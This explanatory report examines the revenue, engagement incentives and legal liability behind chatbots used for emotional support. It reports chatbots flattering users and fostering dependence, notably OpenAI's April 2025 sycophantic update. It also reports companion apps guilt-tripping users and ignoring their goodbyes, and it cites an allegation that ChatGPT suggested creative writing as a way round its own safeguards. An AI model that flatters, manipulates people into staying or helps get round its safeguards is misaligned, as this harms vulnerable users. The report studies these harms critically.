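OpenAI's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That is well above the $35 billion the company has projected for 2026 as a whole, because sales were lower earlier in the year. Dividing it by the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September gives:

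$50 billion ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ $42 per user per year

The same sum for advertising, at the pace before the holidays, gives:

$2 billion ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ $1.67 per user per year

The ad figure rises to $2.50 at the $3 billion pace that Friar gave after Cyber Monday. That pace extrapolates from holiday shopping, so it may overstate revenue for a full year. The $2 billion figure is safer, though it also reflects only one moment in a business that had reached $1 billion as recently as August. *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026) also reports the $1 billion milestone.

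At $3 a click, $1.67 equals roughly one click every two years. Advertisers can also pay for views, and the winner in this kind of auction usually pays less than its maximum bid, so the real number of clicks is uncertain. Still, ads currently earn very little from a typical user.

Neither average measures the revenue from someone who uses ChatGPT for emotional support. The $42 includes money from businesses, whose employees may use ChatGPT only for work. It also combines a majority who probably pay nothing with a minority whose plans start at $96 a year in the United States. The $1.67 understates the average ad revenue from people who see ads, because it also counts subscribers who never see them.

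Averages also include revenue from users who would stay even if OpenAI stopped having these conversations. To decide whether to continue, OpenAI needs to know how much revenue it would lose by stopping.

### How the answer moves with retention

If the same share of users leaves every month, the average stay in months is 1 divided by that share. Reducing monthly departures from 5% to 4% therefore lengthens the average stay from 20 months to 25. Multiplying the average stay by monthly revenue per user gives the total revenue from an average user. In the table below, OpenAI earns 14 cents a month ($1.67 a year) from a free user. The Go column excludes ad revenue.

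| Share who stay each month | Average stay | Free user, ads only | Go, $8 a month | Plan at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 months | $2.78 | $160 | $400 |
| 96% | 25 months | $3.47 | $200 | $500 |
| 98% | 50 months | $6.94 | $400 | $1,000 |

Suppose emotional support raises monthly retention from 95% to 96%, which extends the average user's stay from 20 months to 25. OpenAI then gains $100 in revenue from a subscriber on the $20 plan, but only 69 cents from a free user. If each user's emotional conversations cost 5 cents a month in computing (an invented figure), they cost $1.25 over 25 months, so OpenAI comes out nearly $99 ahead on the subscriber and loses 56 cents on the free user.

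The free user may still be worth keeping because she might subscribe one day. If emotional support raises the chance of that by just one percentage point, and she would then pay $20 a month for 20 months, it adds $4 to the expected revenue from her. That is more than the company would earn from showing her ads for 25 months. For a free user, the chance of an upgrade probably matters more than advertising.

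The revenue OpenAI has at stake is its total revenue multiplied by the share of users who seek support and the share of those users who would leave if refused. Gross and van Kolfschooten estimate that around 10% of users seek support. If these users bring in as much as the average user and 5% of them would leave, OpenAI would lose $250 million a year, or half a percent of its revenue. If 1% would leave, it would lose $50 million, and if 20% would, $1 billion. At 5%, the loss in ad revenue alone would be $10 million.

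So the money at stake is probably small compared with OpenAI's total revenue, unless refusal would drive away a large share of these users. But OpenAI has reason to care about losing even 1% of its revenue. Its run rate had not grown for two months by the end of November, and EconoTimes reports that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

The calculation depends most on how many people would leave, and that number is a guess. The revenue figures reported for OpenAI do not separate people who seek emotional support from other users, so we can't tell from them whether those people stay longer or pay more. In the first American survey, most of the young people who had sought mental-health advice from chatbots did so at least monthly, but people who use chatbots for homework come back too. OpenAI could compare people who seek emotional support with its other users, but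 until a company publishes such a comparison, the idea that they are especially loyal remains an inference from incentives.

### How the business models differ

Anthropic says in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude will stay ad-free, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no advertiser influence on replies. The company earns its money from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists the same policy in a survey of company positions as of May 2026. The policy could still change, since Anthropic says only that it would be transparent about its reasons if it needed to revisit the decision.

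Anthropic's main argument against ads is that they create bad incentives. When a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with ads has a reason to look for something to sell as well as for the cause. Anthropic adds that even ads kept separate from the replies would reward the company for getting people to spend longer with Claude and return more often, when the most useful conversation might be short.

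This is a good argument against ads, but subscriptions also give companies an incentive to keep people coming back. Anthropic loses money when a subscriber cancels, so it too has a reason not to rebuff one who brings up her panic attacks. A free user who talks about her depression earns Anthropic as little as she would earn OpenAI under the mental-health rule. The companies differ more in what they can earn from her other conversations, because only OpenAI can sell ads against them.

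OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. According to a column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), this is the hardest of the company's advertising pledges to keep. Every extra eligible conversation is another chance to show an ad, so OpenAI now has a financial incentive to break the pledge. It did not have this incentive when it relied on subscriptions.

Meta depends on ads far more heavily, getting about 98% of its revenue from them, according to the same column. It can also profit from a conversation without putting an ad in it. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) describes Meta's announcement that it would use people's conversations with its AI to target ads on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about health this way. If that exclusion works,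 Meta earns nothing directly when someone tells its assistant about depression, but it may still earn money from Instagram ads based on other things the person mentions, such as a new puppy.

Google sells ads in and around AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that Google insisted in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. If that still holds, a conversation about anxiety in Gemini earns no ad money either. But Google has another reason to keep the user, because if she gets into the habit of asking ChatGPT about everything, she will do fewer of the searches that Google sells ads against.

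The incentive is strongest for companion chatbots, because their makers sell the relationship itself. A lonely man who talks to a companion every evening is using the product as its maker intended. OpenAI could refuse emotional conversations and still sell help with spreadsheets, but a companion company that refused them would have almost nothing left to sell. Some of these companies can also earn money from ads. Gross and van Kolfschooten quote Character.AI's privacy policy, which lists "tailored advertising" among the uses of people's information.

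### The case that these users lose money

One could argue that OpenAI would be better off without these conversations. They earn no ad money where the rule applies, and they may cost more than others to serve, since OpenAI sends the sensitive ones to reasoning models. The safety work around them also costs money, and one serious lawsuit could cost more than thousands of these users bring in.

People who use chatbots for emotional support are not obviously the best customers. According to the investment firm a16z, most people use AI for tasks such as emails, searches and advice and don't pay for it, while programmers are among the most committed users and find even $200 a month reasonable. The firm offers this as an anecdote, but if it is right, a company short of computing power would do better to use it on programmers than on free users seeking emotional support.

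Advertising to users who confide in a chatbot can also damage a company's reputation. After OpenAI announced its plans for ads, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to the company about users' emotional connection with the chatbot and asked how it would protect them from manipulation and exploitation. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) had already described this problem as the "fake friend dilemma", in which a chatbot exploits a user's trust to serve some other goal. Few brands would want their logo under a conversation about self-harm, and OpenAI says its placement rules exist partly to give advertisers a suitable environment.

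The argument that emotional conversations lose money is probably right for some users. A free user who comes only to talk about her depression, never asks about anything an advertiser could sell, and will never subscribe costs the company money and brings in none. The argument is much weaker for a subscriber who uses ChatGPT for work all day and talks about her marriage at night. The company could lose her whole subscription if it turned those conversations away, and she may cost little to keep.

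OpenAI knows which of the two users is paying. In principle, it could offer emotional support only to subscribers, and the retention figures above suggest that this might be the most profitable policy. But it would mean charging people for comfort in a crisis, and press coverage of that could do the company far more damage than the computing costs of supporting free users.

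## Engagement: when keeping users and helping them diverge

A company that makes its money by keeping users may lose some of them when they get better. Critics of general-purpose assistants often argue this way, and the argument has three premises:

1. Chatbot companies reward engagement, meaning how often and how long people use the product.
2. People who rely on a chatbot emotionally use it more.
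3. Good therapy aims to end the patient's need for it.

If all of these are true, a company gains when care never ends, even if nobody there wants that. A man whose chatbot only soothes his panic attacks will be back the next night, whereas he would stop opening it at 2 a.m. if he learned to manage them.

### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that less time spent in ChatGPT is often "a sign it worked", but it does track return visits.

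Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to show how the company came to value return visits. In early 2023 it hired an audience-measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people came back had become an important measure. That October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

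So the first premise is true of return visits, at least at OpenAI. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI rewards long sessions, and a flat monthly fee gives it little reason to. For Google and Anthropic, the premise is an inference from their business models.

OpenAI's defence is that people return because ChatGPT is useful, which is surely true of most of them. But a woman who comes back every day because she can no longer make a decision without the chatbot adds as much to the count of daily users as one who comes back because it is helping her.

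### How approval enters training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval affects a chatbot both when the company trains the model and when it chooses which version to release. The company first trains a model on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, the company scores them using a set of reward signals, and it adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

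How much weight each signal gets can decide what the model learns. With only two signals, the score would be:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a user complains that her sister is selfish for missing her birthday. One reply asks what was going on in the sister's life, and gets invented scores of 0.7 for quality and 0.4 for approval. Another agrees that the sister is selfish, and gets 0.5 and 0.8. If quality has a weight of 0.9 and approval 0.1, the questioning reply scores higher, 0.67 to 0.53. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing reply scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58. The ranking switches when approval's weight passes one third, and an engineer could raise it past that point while trying to make the model more helpful.

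GPT-4o became the model behind ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their choices, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. People involved in the training also said the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users.

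### The April 2025 update

User approval took priority at both stages of the sycophantic update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. In training, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Engineers then narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tried them on small groups of users (A/B testing). A version known internally as HH performed best. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated people excessively. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have resolved the disagreement,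 although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH on 25 April because the users who had tried it liked it.

Users objected to the update, posting examples of its absurd flattery, and within three days OpenAI had begun to withdraw it. OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A user can laugh off such a reply about a silly business idea, but may act on one about whether to stop taking medication.

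OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to change its training techniques. Sam Altman acknowledged that the version it restored was too sycophantic as well, and that version stayed the default until August.

The release of HH is the best-documented case of OpenAI choosing return visits and approval over the judgement of its own staff. It is a single case, from before the company tested for sycophancy. It also shows that short tests can mislead a company about its commercial interests, because HH's popularity in a trial poorly predicted how the public would react.

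### Whether reliance brings people back

The second premise is harder to test, because people who are already lonely may use chatbots more. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

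People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But they chose how far to exceed the five-minute minimum, so loneliness could have led them to use it more. MIT Media Lab's *Affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the researchers' own summary, describes these links as correlations and "not causal". The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

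The randomised comparisons fit the second premise less well. With time spent held constant, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, by 0.03 on a four-point scale, but less emotionally dependent, by 0.06 on a five-point scale. The personal conversations were also shorter, averaging 5.1 minutes a day against 6.0. People used the engaging voice for longer than text, but were less dependent for the same amount of use. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), people who began the month highly dependent improved more with the engaging voice than with text. However, the personal conversations followed daily prompts, such as what the participant felt most grateful for, and answering these is not much like confiding in a chatbot when nobody else is awake.

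A larger British trial provides better support. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or British policy.

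The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging at first, on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging at the twentieth session. Over the same weeks, people grew sadder about ending their conversations, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence forming. Among every 11 people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking version, one more showed this pattern than among every 11 who discussed policy with a cold version. None of this improved their mental health. People who discussed emotional matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, though apparently because the policy group had improved.

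The emotional group also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance. Part of that gap comes from how reliance was measured. The questions asked whether people acted on the chatbot's advice and wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions, while few people need to act on advice about pensions policy. Because the researchers fixed the number of sessions, they could measure only whether people wanted to return. The participants came from the general population, so people in treatment for depression might respond differently.

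Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was moderately relationship-seeking, not far below the level at which attachment peaked in the trial. Companies that select for what users like would be expected to produce this pattern, but it doesn't show that they selected for attachment.

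### Saying goodbye

Companion chatbots are a more direct example of design that keeps people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six companion apps by having a language model play a human user, exchange a few messages and then say goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, some pressed the user with questions, and others ignored the goodbye.

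Some people who use general-purpose assistants for support describe a milder version of these tactics, though the tactics themselves don't prove anything about ChatGPT or Claude, whose makers sell more than a relationship. *Engagement-Optimized Care*, a Data & Society study by Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), followed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose assistants at least weekly for their mental or emotional health. All 18 gave interviews, eight kept diaries for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a second interview at the end.

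Several participants complained that the chatbot ended every reply with another question. One told it to stop, and it replied that it wouldn't bother her any more, which annoyed her because it still had the last word. Diary entries described sessions of fifteen minutes to four hours. A man who cut back after long daily use said he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal". Most had started with work or school tasks rather than therapy and drifted into personal matters, sometimes without noticing.

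They also said the chatbot helped them. It was cheap and always available, and they could repeat the same complaint without tiring anyone. Most used it to fill gaps in their other support rather than replace it.

The study is good evidence of how reliance feels, but its small, self-selected sample makes it weak evidence of how common reliance is. Vecchione and colleagues disclose that they began with the view that current governance of this use is inadequate. Recruitment required weekly use, which excluded anyone who had felt better after a month and stopped. Such people are the best counterexample to the claim that chatbots keep users from finishing. The researchers had no access to company records, so the term "engagement-optimized" in the title rests mostly on how the products behave and what participants inferred from that behavior.

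### Whether good therapy ends

Many treatments are meant to end. A course of cognitive behavioural therapy for panic attacks typically lasts a few months and teaches skills that the patient keeps using alone. Vecchione and colleagues add that the gaps between sessions are part of the treatment, because patients use them to practise, but a chatbot that answers at any hour removes those gaps.

But good care does not always end. Some people with recurrent depression benefit from seeing a therapist for years, and nobody thinks a friendship has failed because it continues. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, most participants thought the relationship had been good for them, and one said her companion's support helped her keep taking her medication. If these users are relying on their companions, that reliance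 may be useful.

Human therapists also have a financial reason to keep patients, since those who charge by the session lose income when a patient recovers. But they have a professional duty to stop when treatment no longer helps, and a waiting list lets them fill the empty hour within a week. OpenAI has no such duty and no waiting list. It can add users without dropping any, so when one leaves, that doesn't open a place for someone who would make up the loss.

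The argument is weakest where it assumes that a user who recovers will leave. She might leave a companion app or an app that offers only therapy. But a subscriber who also uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets still needs it for them after her depression lifts, and may use it more if she goes back to work. When she recovers, OpenAI loses some late-night conversations that earned it nothing extra. The conflict between keeping users and helping them is sharper for someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for comfort, because she has little reason to keep paying once she no longer needs it.

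### Why competition may not improve the care

Therapy is a credence good, meaning that users can't reliably judge its quality even after receiving it. Someone who has talked to a chatbot about her marriage for three months can't see how the marriage would have gone without it. She knows how each conversation made her feel, so she rewards that. Companies therefore face less pressure to compete on the quality of care than they would if users could recognise it.

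In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this preference by having 500 Americans describe a personal problem to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who picked the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

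In a longer trial by the same team, 1,364 adults either used no chatbot or had twelve conversations over three weeks with one of the three kinds. The topics were ones where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the agreeable chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them, but their emotional well-being was no better than that of people with the other chatbots. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. A company that looked only at its users' ratings would have judged the agreeable chatbot the best product.

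Suppose a rival offers a chatbot that is better at helping people recover but less pleasant to talk to. Users will notice the unpleasantness on the first evening, but they may never notice their recovery or may credit it to something else, such as a new job, so the rival loses customers despite providing better care. OpenAI's Code Orange looks like an example of this pressure. Turley said the company was facing the greatest competition in its history, and the complaint was that users weren't warming to a model that experts considered safer.

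Competition does discourage flattery that people can see, as it did in April 2025, and the most extreme relationship-seeking version in the British trial put people off. Several of the Data & Society participants had written instructions telling their chatbots not to flatter them, and some had chosen Claude because they preferred Anthropic's privacy terms. Users can choose a chatbot based on what they can read or feel, but they can't easily detect moderate, well-written agreement.

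A second problem, which would remain even if users could judge their care perfectly, is that most of the benefit of recovering from depression goes to the user, her family and her employer. Suppose her recovery is worth $10,000 a year to them and makes her ten percentage points more likely to keep a $240-a-year subscription. The company would gain an average of $24 a year, so it would have no financial reason to spend $30 a year on an improvement that led to her recovery.

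### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice taken away the model that users found easiest to confide in. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that people using the hashtag #keep4o described the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as cold. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% said the writer depended on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how the most upset users felt but not how many there were.

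Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which draws on 61,846 #keep4o posts up to March 2026, lists OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations as one cause of the continuing dispute, because people who selected GPT-4o could not be sure of getting it. In October 2025 Altman told users that some people really loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want".

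OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it did so because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Its officials also said privately that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people the Journal interviewed. The 0.1% figure understates the model's appeal, since by then users had to pay at least $20 a month and select it again for each new chat. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this share could still mean about 100,000 people, and the Journal thought the number could be several times that.

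More than 20,000 people signed petitions. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt, called getting rid of it "evil". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend. After an earlier change to GPT-4o, one of the Data & Society participants tried to move his companion to another platform and called the result "a xerox of a Xerox".

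OpenAI responded by making its newer models warmer. It gave users a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and promised fewer preachy replies. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI changed the tone and conversational flow of a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, in direct response to user feedback.

These events are evidence against the view that OpenAI simply maximises engagement. It withdrew GPT-4o, which it credited with rapid growth, and never restored it for free users. But it kept selling the model to the people most likely to cancel, and gave it up only after most of them had moved on. By then, even 100,000 subscribers at $20 a month were worth only $24 million a year.

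### What the companies say in reply

OpenAI's own test showed a large rise in good responses to difficult mental-health conversations during 2025, and outside evaluations partly support this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o that October. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems and giving specific advice, but it still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab found it much better in simulated crises but still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI has improved more on sudden, visible harm than on slow dependence, which is the harm the engagement argument is about.

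The companies also have a reason to avoid harming users, because harm damages trust in them. The April 2025 backlash supports this, as do the lawsuits over GPT-4o, in which some lawyers allege that OpenAI put engagement before safety. But a company loses trust only when somebody notices the harm, and until 2025 OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. People who depend on a chatbot may also be the last to lose trust in it. Many of the users most attached to GPT-4o campaigned to keep it.

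The documented facts are that OpenAI tracked return visits, released a version that scored well on them despite warnings from its own staff, and later set a target for daily users. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher there, said that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", which is evidence that some employees knew of the risk. None of this shows what anyone at OpenAI intended, and no public document shows anyone choosing to keep users unwell or rejecting a change because people who recovered would leave.

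A company could end up with a chatbot that encourages dependence without anyone choosing to build one. If a version that makes users slightly more dependent brings more of them back, it will do better in an A/B test, and the engineers will see only that users seem to like it. So good intentions offer little protection unless the company also measures how users are doing.

OpenAI could find out how serious the conflict is by asking consenting users about their symptoms, asking again three months later, and checking whether those who improved came back less often. If they kept using ChatGPT for everything else, the company would lose little by helping people reach the point where they no longer need it as a therapist.

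## Liability: what harm costs the company, and what knowledge costs it

If OpenAI surveyed its users' symptoms, it would find that some were getting worse, and a lawyer could later ask what the company had done in response. How much this could cost OpenAI depends on what the law lets a harmed user, or a dead user's family, sue for. By December 2026, families and state governments had filed dozens of lawsuits over chatbot conversations, but no court appears to have decided whether the maker of a general-purpose assistant must pay for harm to someone's mental health.

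### The routes to liability

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the company owed the user a duty of care, that it took too little care, and that this caused the harm. To judge how much care is enough, American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk. Judge Learned Hand put the comparison as a formula in 1947, under which it is careless to leave out a precaution if

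B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that making ChatGPT's safeguards hold up in long conversations would cost $4 million and remove a one-in-two chance of a death that a court values at $10 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so the company should have paid for the precaution. (All three numbers are invented.)

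The duty of care can be harder to establish, because people generally have no duty to rescue strangers. The issue came up early in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had allegedly fallen in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes her reasoning that by releasing the app the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control.

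In a defective-design claim under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable if its design was unreasonably dangerous, no matter how careful the company was. Plaintiffs often try to prove the danger by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. But strict product liability covers products, not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If a judge agrees, the strict-liability claims fail.

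Courts disagree about whether software is a product or a service. In 2023 one California judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court there looked at each disputed feature separately. Conway treated Character.AI as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its lack of an age check, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

That distinction is hard to apply to therapeutic use. An age check is a feature, but when a chatbot agrees with a paranoid man that his family is spying on him, the harm comes from what the words mean. Plaintiffs therefore target the company's design decisions. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself, sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. The law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes their allegation that the company designed the model to foster dependency by giving it a memory for intimate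 details, human-like mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy".

A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must show that the company knew or should have known of a risk and did not adequately disclose it, and that a warning would have changed what happened. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes warns users about wrong answers, but not that they may come to depend on the conversations or that the safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer.

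States mostly rely on consumer-protection law, under which an attorney general can accuse a company of misleading the public about a product's safety. The state usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in the state had led him to sue, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Garcia also alleged deception, partly because Character.AI offered characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist". OpenAI doesn't present ChatGPT that way, so it is less exposed to that kind of deception claim and to claims of unlicensed practice.

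None of these claims is malpractice, the claim a patient would bring against her therapist. Malpractice requires a professional relationship. A therapist who accepts a patient must treat her as competently as an ordinary member of the profession would, and another therapist can testify to what that requires. In California, a therapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must also take reasonable steps to protect that person.

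A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But staying outside the profession can also expose a company to larger damages, because California's limit on what patients can recover for pain and suffering covers only licensed health professionals.

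### The defences

A disclaimer costs a company almost nothing and can help it defend against a claim that its chatbot got a fact wrong. Thyagarajan reports in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* that in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against a radio host about whom ChatGPT had made false statements. But Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation claim over Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini. Defamation depends partly on whether a reader would take the words as fact, and a disclaimer can affect that. Whether the words are taken as fact matters much less when a chatbot has allegedly encouraged a suicidal user, because a reply can do that without stating anything false.

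A company can also argue that the user misused the chatbot, for example by pretending to write a story. This defense generally works only if the company could not have foreseen the misuse. The Raines try to counter it by alleging that ChatGPT itself brought up creative writing as a way round its safeguards. Transluce found in 2026 that newer models still sometimes handled fiction about suicide poorly, so a company would now struggle to call that misuse unforeseeable.

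Causation is probably the strongest defence in a suicide case. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the death, although they make exceptions. OpenAI used this defence in its answer to the Raines. It argued that Adam had told ChatGPT of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

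A suicide by someone who used ChatGPT proves very little about whether the chatbot caused it. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would kill themselves every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The plaintiffs' main evidence is the word-for-word record of the conversation, which few earlier suicide cases have had.

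Some plaintiffs also try to rule out other causes. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy named Mathias Habib, alleges that he had no history of mental-health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. No trial has tested either side's account of these deaths.

The free-speech defence rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages in a private lawsuit. Character.AI argued in its motion to dismiss that courts had consistently used the amendment to reject claims that harmful speech led to a suicide, and AEI, a think tank, called the supporting precedent "a mountain". Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". However, she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, the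 Free Speech Center reports.

Goldman finds her hesitation baffling, since speech is words strung together. He also thinks it makes no sense to separate an app's design from its expression, because the design is itself expressive. He is probably right that chatbot replies are speech. But older cases of this kind often involved songs, films or games that a company distributed to everyone, while a chatbot writes its reply for one person, who may have just described plans to die. A court could accept that the reply is speech and still find the company liable for it.

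Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from civil claims over content that others provide, so Facebook can invoke it when a user posts something harmful. It applies poorly to chatbots because the company's own model writes the reply. Even social media companies can't always rely on it. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge rejected their Section 230 arguments and sent claims about young users' mental health to trial.

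### What courts have decided so far

| Case | Who sued, and over what | What a court had decided by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida | Mother of a 14-year-old | Most claims could proceed (May 2025); the parties then settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, San Francisco | Parents of a 16-year-old | No known ruling on whether OpenAI is liable |
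| Proceeding No. 5431, San Francisco | Users and families, in 33 coordinated suits | Coordination and the choice of lead lawyers |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal court in California | Estate of a man who killed his mother and himself | The case need not wait for a similar one in state court (April 2026) |
| Suits by Florida, eight other states and Oregon | State governments, mainly over safety claims and children | No known ruling on whether OpenAI is liable |

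The ruling in *Garcia* is the most informative of these, but it decided only which claims could proceed. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Judge Conway found that most of Garcia's would, but she dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

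In January 2026 Google and Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits without admitting liability, Fortune (2026) reported. *Garcia* ended before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq. The best-known ruling, issued in that case, concerns a companion chatbot, and no higher court has reviewed its reasoning about speech or products.

A company that faces many similar suits has a reason to pay to settle the first one before trial. Suppose OpenAI faces 33 suits and has an even chance of losing the first trial. If a loss would make each of the other 32 cost $1 million more to settle, avoiding the trial is worth $16 million on top of what the first case itself is worth. But a settlement can attract new plaintiffs, and it gives courts and legislatures no guidance on what the law requires.

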